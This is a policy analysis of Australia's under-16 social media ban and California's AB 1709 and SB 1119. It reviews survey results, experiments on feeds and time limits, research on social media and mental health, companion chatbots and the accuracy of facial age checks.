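The Australian law covers ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, according to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, and risk fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch anything a platform shows to people without an account.

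Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reported that platforms had blocked more than 300,000 others by March. Meta (2026) counted more than 750,000 removals on Facebook and Instagram by the end of June. These are counts of accounts, and one child may have had several or can open another after losing one.

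Surveys give a better idea of how many children the law affected. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the law began and again in March and April 2026.

| Measure | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
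| Children with a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Children with a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Children with an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% (could be chance) |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, and roughly seven in ten of those who had an account before the law still had one afterwards. About three in five children used social media every day both before and after the law. The survey had no comparison group, so its results could reflect other changes as well as the law. The children were also a few months older the second time, and more of them would normally have had accounts by then, so the law may have had a slightly larger effect than the figures suggest.

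*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tried to supply the missing comparison group by following 408 adolescents and comparing those just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should differ in little except whether the law applies to them, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would be evidence that the law works. The estimated jump in daily use was about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −92 to +83 points, which is too wide to show whether the law reduced use, increased it or had no effect.

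The comparison was imprecise because only 87 adolescents were close enough to 16 to be included. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference as big as 90% versus 45%, which few people would have expected in the law's first three months. Their simpler figures are slightly more favorable to the law. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. An effective law would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because the older group had only 100 members.

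Later figures are no more encouraging. In June, a commercial poll found that 78% of under-16s still used social media, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026) reported in August that use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat was growing among children aged 10 to 15. Those data come from Qustodio, a parental control app, and families who install it may not be typical.

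People who favour the ban read the early results differently. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues, who point out that the first 4.7 million accounts belonged to an estimated 2.5 million children. In an editorial summarized by BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba warns against judging the policy by its poor implementation. That is fair to the policy, but a legislature choosing among laws has to consider how companies will carry them out, often reluctantly.

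### How children kept their accounts

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
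| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which hides the user's location | 7.4% |

Half of these children therefore had at least one account that no platform had checked. AB 1709 should do better here, because platforms must check a user's age before turning on a personalised feed or autoplay. It may do worse on the second reason, because the device signal relies on a declared age, and more than a third of the Australian children who kept accounts already had a false age on them.

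Some platforms made their own age checks easy to beat. eSafety's March 2026 compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age*, found that some let under-16s repeat the same check until it classed them as 16 or over. The regulator told FBC News that one platform had allowed an average of 24 face scans a day before it reversed the practice. If a 15-year-old had a 20% chance of passing each scan and the scans were independent, she would have a 99.5% chance of passing at least once in 24 attempts. Scans of the same face are not independent, but she can make them less alike by changing the lighting, the angle or her make-up.

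Stricter age checks can change what people do. Barnes and colleagues cite research showing that visits to pornographic sites in the UK fell by 30% to 50% after the sites had to check ages. VPN subscriptions also surged there, in some cases by more than 1,000%, so part of the fall may come from visitors who now appear to be in another country. Few Australian children have used a VPN so far, probably because they have had little need of one.

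### Wellbeing and social pressure

Three months after the Australian ban began, children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing had not changed. They did not spend more time on sport or with friends. When eSafety asked them how the law had affected them, 65.4% said it had made no difference, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before the ban began, 43.8% had expected a negative effect.

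The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) published much more positive results in June. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of two waves, and most of the parents and children reported benefits for children's mental health, although half the children had kept at least some accounts. FOSI asked people what they thought had happened, whereas eSafety also asked the same questions about mood and sleep before and after the law. Repeating the same questions is the better guide to whether children's health changed, since people who support a law may notice improvements because they expect them.

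Early figures from Australia show that the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and that fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. This supports an argument for rules that no parent can waive, because a child whose family is alone in refusing social media is left out, but misses less if friends are off it too. However, these figures show a shift in opinion, which may have been caused by news coverage of the ban rather than by children losing their accounts.

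eSafety itself considers it too early to judge the outcomes. It scheduled a 12-month survey for November and December 2026. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, have set out a separate study that will measure adolescents' mental health in four waves.

### Experiments on feeds, autoplay, notifications and time limits

AB 1709 lets children keep their accounts but changes how the service works, so experiments that changed one feature at a time are more relevant to it than evidence from a ban on accounts.

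The largest experiment on feeds took place around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, who published the results in *Science* in 2023, replaced the usual ranked feeds of thousands of consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, though some moved part of their time to other apps. Switching should be harder under AB 1709 because the ban applies to all covered platforms. The study focused on politics and found no significant effect on polarization. Users also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, so removing personalised ranking does not necessarily make a feed healthier.

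The evidence on autoplay is thinner. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had 76 American Netflix users turn it off, and they then watched less per session and per day. Netflix episodes are much longer than TikTok videos, so the effect may not be the same size on TikTok, but its direction is what the California legislature expected.

In a two-week experiment with 237 people in India, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues delivered some participants' notifications in three batches a day and gave others none. People who received batches felt less stressed and more in control of their phones, but those who received none felt more anxious and worried more about missing something. SB 1119 is closer to the second approach, since it turns off a chatbot's push notifications unless a parent changes the setting. However, a child may have less reason to worry about missing a chatbot's messages than about missing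 messages from friends.

There is some evidence that time limits help young adults. Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked 143 American students either to use social media as usual or to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day. After three weeks, the students with limits reported less loneliness, and those who had started out more depressed reported clearly fewer symptoms of depression. The students knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Ten minutes per app is far stricter than the two hours a day in Meta's settlement with the states.

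None of these four experiments tested children under 16, but they make it plausible that AB 1709 will reduce the time younger teenagers spend on social media. Whether that will make them healthier is part of a larger dispute.

### Does social media cause poor mental health?

Researchers broadly agree that teenagers who use social media heavily report more anxiety and depression on average. They disagree about how strong the link is and what causes it. Social media may harm teenagers, unhappy teenagers may turn to social media, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both the unhappiness and the heavy use.

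*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, one of the stronger studies suggesting harm, used yearly data on the same Australian adolescents between the ages of 12 and 18. Those who spent more than two hours a day on social media had a higher risk of severe depressive symptoms and poor wellbeing a year later, and the estimated risk was greatest at 12 and 13. Because the heavy use came first, it is harder to explain the result by saying that unhappy children use social media more. The age pattern also supports rules that are stricter for younger teenagers, as California's are.

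A British study with a similar design had a different result. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils, who were 11 to 14 during the study, over three school years. Heavier use of social media did not predict more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later, for girls or for boys. The sample was large and covered the same ages at which the Australian study found the greatest risk, so a few unusual teenagers can't explain the disagreement.

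Neither team assigned anyone to use social media more or less. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this by paying large groups of American adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. An index of their happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who left for only one week. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect seemed to come mostly from women under 25, which suggests that an average can understate the effect on some groups.

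The age at which children start using social media may matter too. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 in the weeks before the ban. Those who had started younger reported more anxiety and depression. But age at first use explained only about 5% of the differences in anxiety, and a single survey cannot show whether the early use or the symptoms came first. Having an account explained less than 2%, which suggests that removing accounts may help little if children can still watch without one.

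A review by Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, concludes that the evidence does not support a simple model based on screen time. The risk seems to depend more on a teenager's vulnerability and exposure to harmful posts, including those that algorithms amplify. If so, AB 1709 addresses a more important source of risk than a daily time limit does, because it removes the software that picks the posts. But a teenager can still search for harmful material or follow an account that posts it.

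The evidence therefore supports at most a modest average effect, and perhaps a serious one for a minority. That may be enough to justify a rule that places little burden on most teenagers. But the evidence does not provide the proof of causation that the Supreme Court asked for when it struck down California's law on violent video games.

### Companion chatbots

Common Sense Media, which campaigns for laws like SB 1119, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had used a companion chatbot at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, such as conversation practice, emotional support or romantic role-play. Some of the results don't support the group's case. For example, most teenagers still spent more time with real friends than with chatbots.

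Once both of California's laws are in force, children who lose social media may turn to chatbots instead. Australia's social media ban offers a small test of this. eSafety found no significant change in how often children there used chatbots. In a study by Barnes and colleagues, 23% to 40% of adolescents, depending on age group, said they were spending less time with AI companions since the ban, while 8% to 12% said they were spending more. There is little evidence so far that the ban drove children to chatbots, but most of these children still had access to social media.

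How a chatbot responds to a child in crisis depends heavily on the product. In a test published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers with urgent health problems, including suicidal thoughts, and wrote to 25 chatbots. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately in about 83% of conversations, compared with about 22% for companion apps. The test used short exchanges, while the conversations in Adam Raine's case lasted months. A chatbot that answers a first message well may do worse after hundreds.

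The result supports SB 1119's crisis protocol because it shows that a good response is technically possible and that many companion apps did not give one. It also makes the act's exemption of smaller companies from audits until 2032 seem poorly targeted. Companies have since replaced most of the tested models, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

The two-hour daily limit rests on weaker evidence. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The study cannot show that a two-hour limit would help a 15-year-old, or that it would work better than a limit of one or four hours.

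SB 1119 also relies on parents to link their accounts, and few have done so on social media. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had accounts linked to a parent's. If parents link accounts as rarely on chatbots, most children will keep the act's default settings until they turn 18. The defaults would protect far more children than the parental controls, and the alerts to linked parents would reach very few families.

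### How accurate are age checks near 16?

Software that estimates age from a face works well for telling a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old but is much less reliable for telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The US standards agency, NIST, reported in 2024 that the average error on a large set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. That average covers adults of all ages, and errors for teenagers can be smaller. In the June poll that AdNews reported, 31% of Australian children had had their face scanned, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16.

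The table shows how such errors would affect 1,000 users of each age under AB 1709's fallback check, all halfway between birthdays. It assumes that the software is right on average but typically misses a teenager's age by about 1.2 years in either direction, with errors that follow a normal distribution. These inputs are invented, and the results are rounded.

| True age | If the platform accepts an estimate of 16 or over | If the platform requires an estimate of 18 or over |
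|---|---|---|
| 14 | 160 wrongly admitted | 10 wrongly admitted |
| 15 | 370 wrongly admitted | 50 wrongly admitted |
| 16 | 370 wrongly blocked | 840 wrongly blocked |
| 17 | 160 wrongly blocked | 630 wrongly blocked |

With the lower threshold, the platform wrongly admits 530 of the 2,000 younger users and blocks 530 of the 2,000 older ones. With the higher threshold, it wrongly admits 60 younger users and blocks 1,470 older ones. No threshold removes both errors, but a better algorithm reduces them, as does a second check for people near the cutoff. That check usually requires an identity document or a bank card, which many 16-year-olds don't have.

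California's AB 1709 gives platforms a reason to choose the higher threshold, because it penalises them for negligently admitting a 15-year-old but not for blocking a 17-year-old. Wrongly blocking a user does far less harm in California than in Australia, where a 16-year-old blocked by mistake can lose the whole account.

The device signal is wrong only if somebody typed a false age, so it has no margin of error around 16. Nobody will know how accurate it is across California until companies start using it in January 2027 and somebody compares the signals with users' real ages.

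### Costs for isolated young people

The average child in Australia noticed little change, but the average can hide effects on the children who depend most on the internet for company. Some children told eSafety that they felt more isolated, missed group chats about sport or homework, or found it harder to make plans. Before the ban, others had worried about losing touch with relatives overseas, and one had asked how to swap shifts at work without Snapchat.

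Researchers quoted in The Educator's *Research challenges narrative behind under-16 social media ban* say social media particularly benefits LGBTQI+ teenagers who find supportive networks there and teenagers from cultural minorities who use it to keep up ties. eSafety's three-month survey cannot show whether these groups have suffered, because it included too few trans and gender-diverse children to analyse separately and left comparisons of other minorities to later, larger surveys.

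Australia's social media ban may also have reduced how much news young people get. Daily Excelsior's *Australian teens impacted by social media ban are getting less news* reports on a February 2026 survey of 1,027 Australians aged 10 to 17. Those more affected by the ban were more likely to say that they got less news and had fewer chances to discuss it. These were their own impressions, and nobody had measured how much news they read beforehand.

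Most of these problems should be milder in California, where a 15-year-old can keep her account, her group chats and her contact with relatives abroad. If a platform deletes under-16s' accounts instead, the problems would be much the same as in Australia. Even teenagers who keep their accounts would lose the recommendations that, as EFF objected, help isolated teenagers find one another. The experiments on adults' feeds did not measure how many teenagers find support that way, or how many find something harmful.
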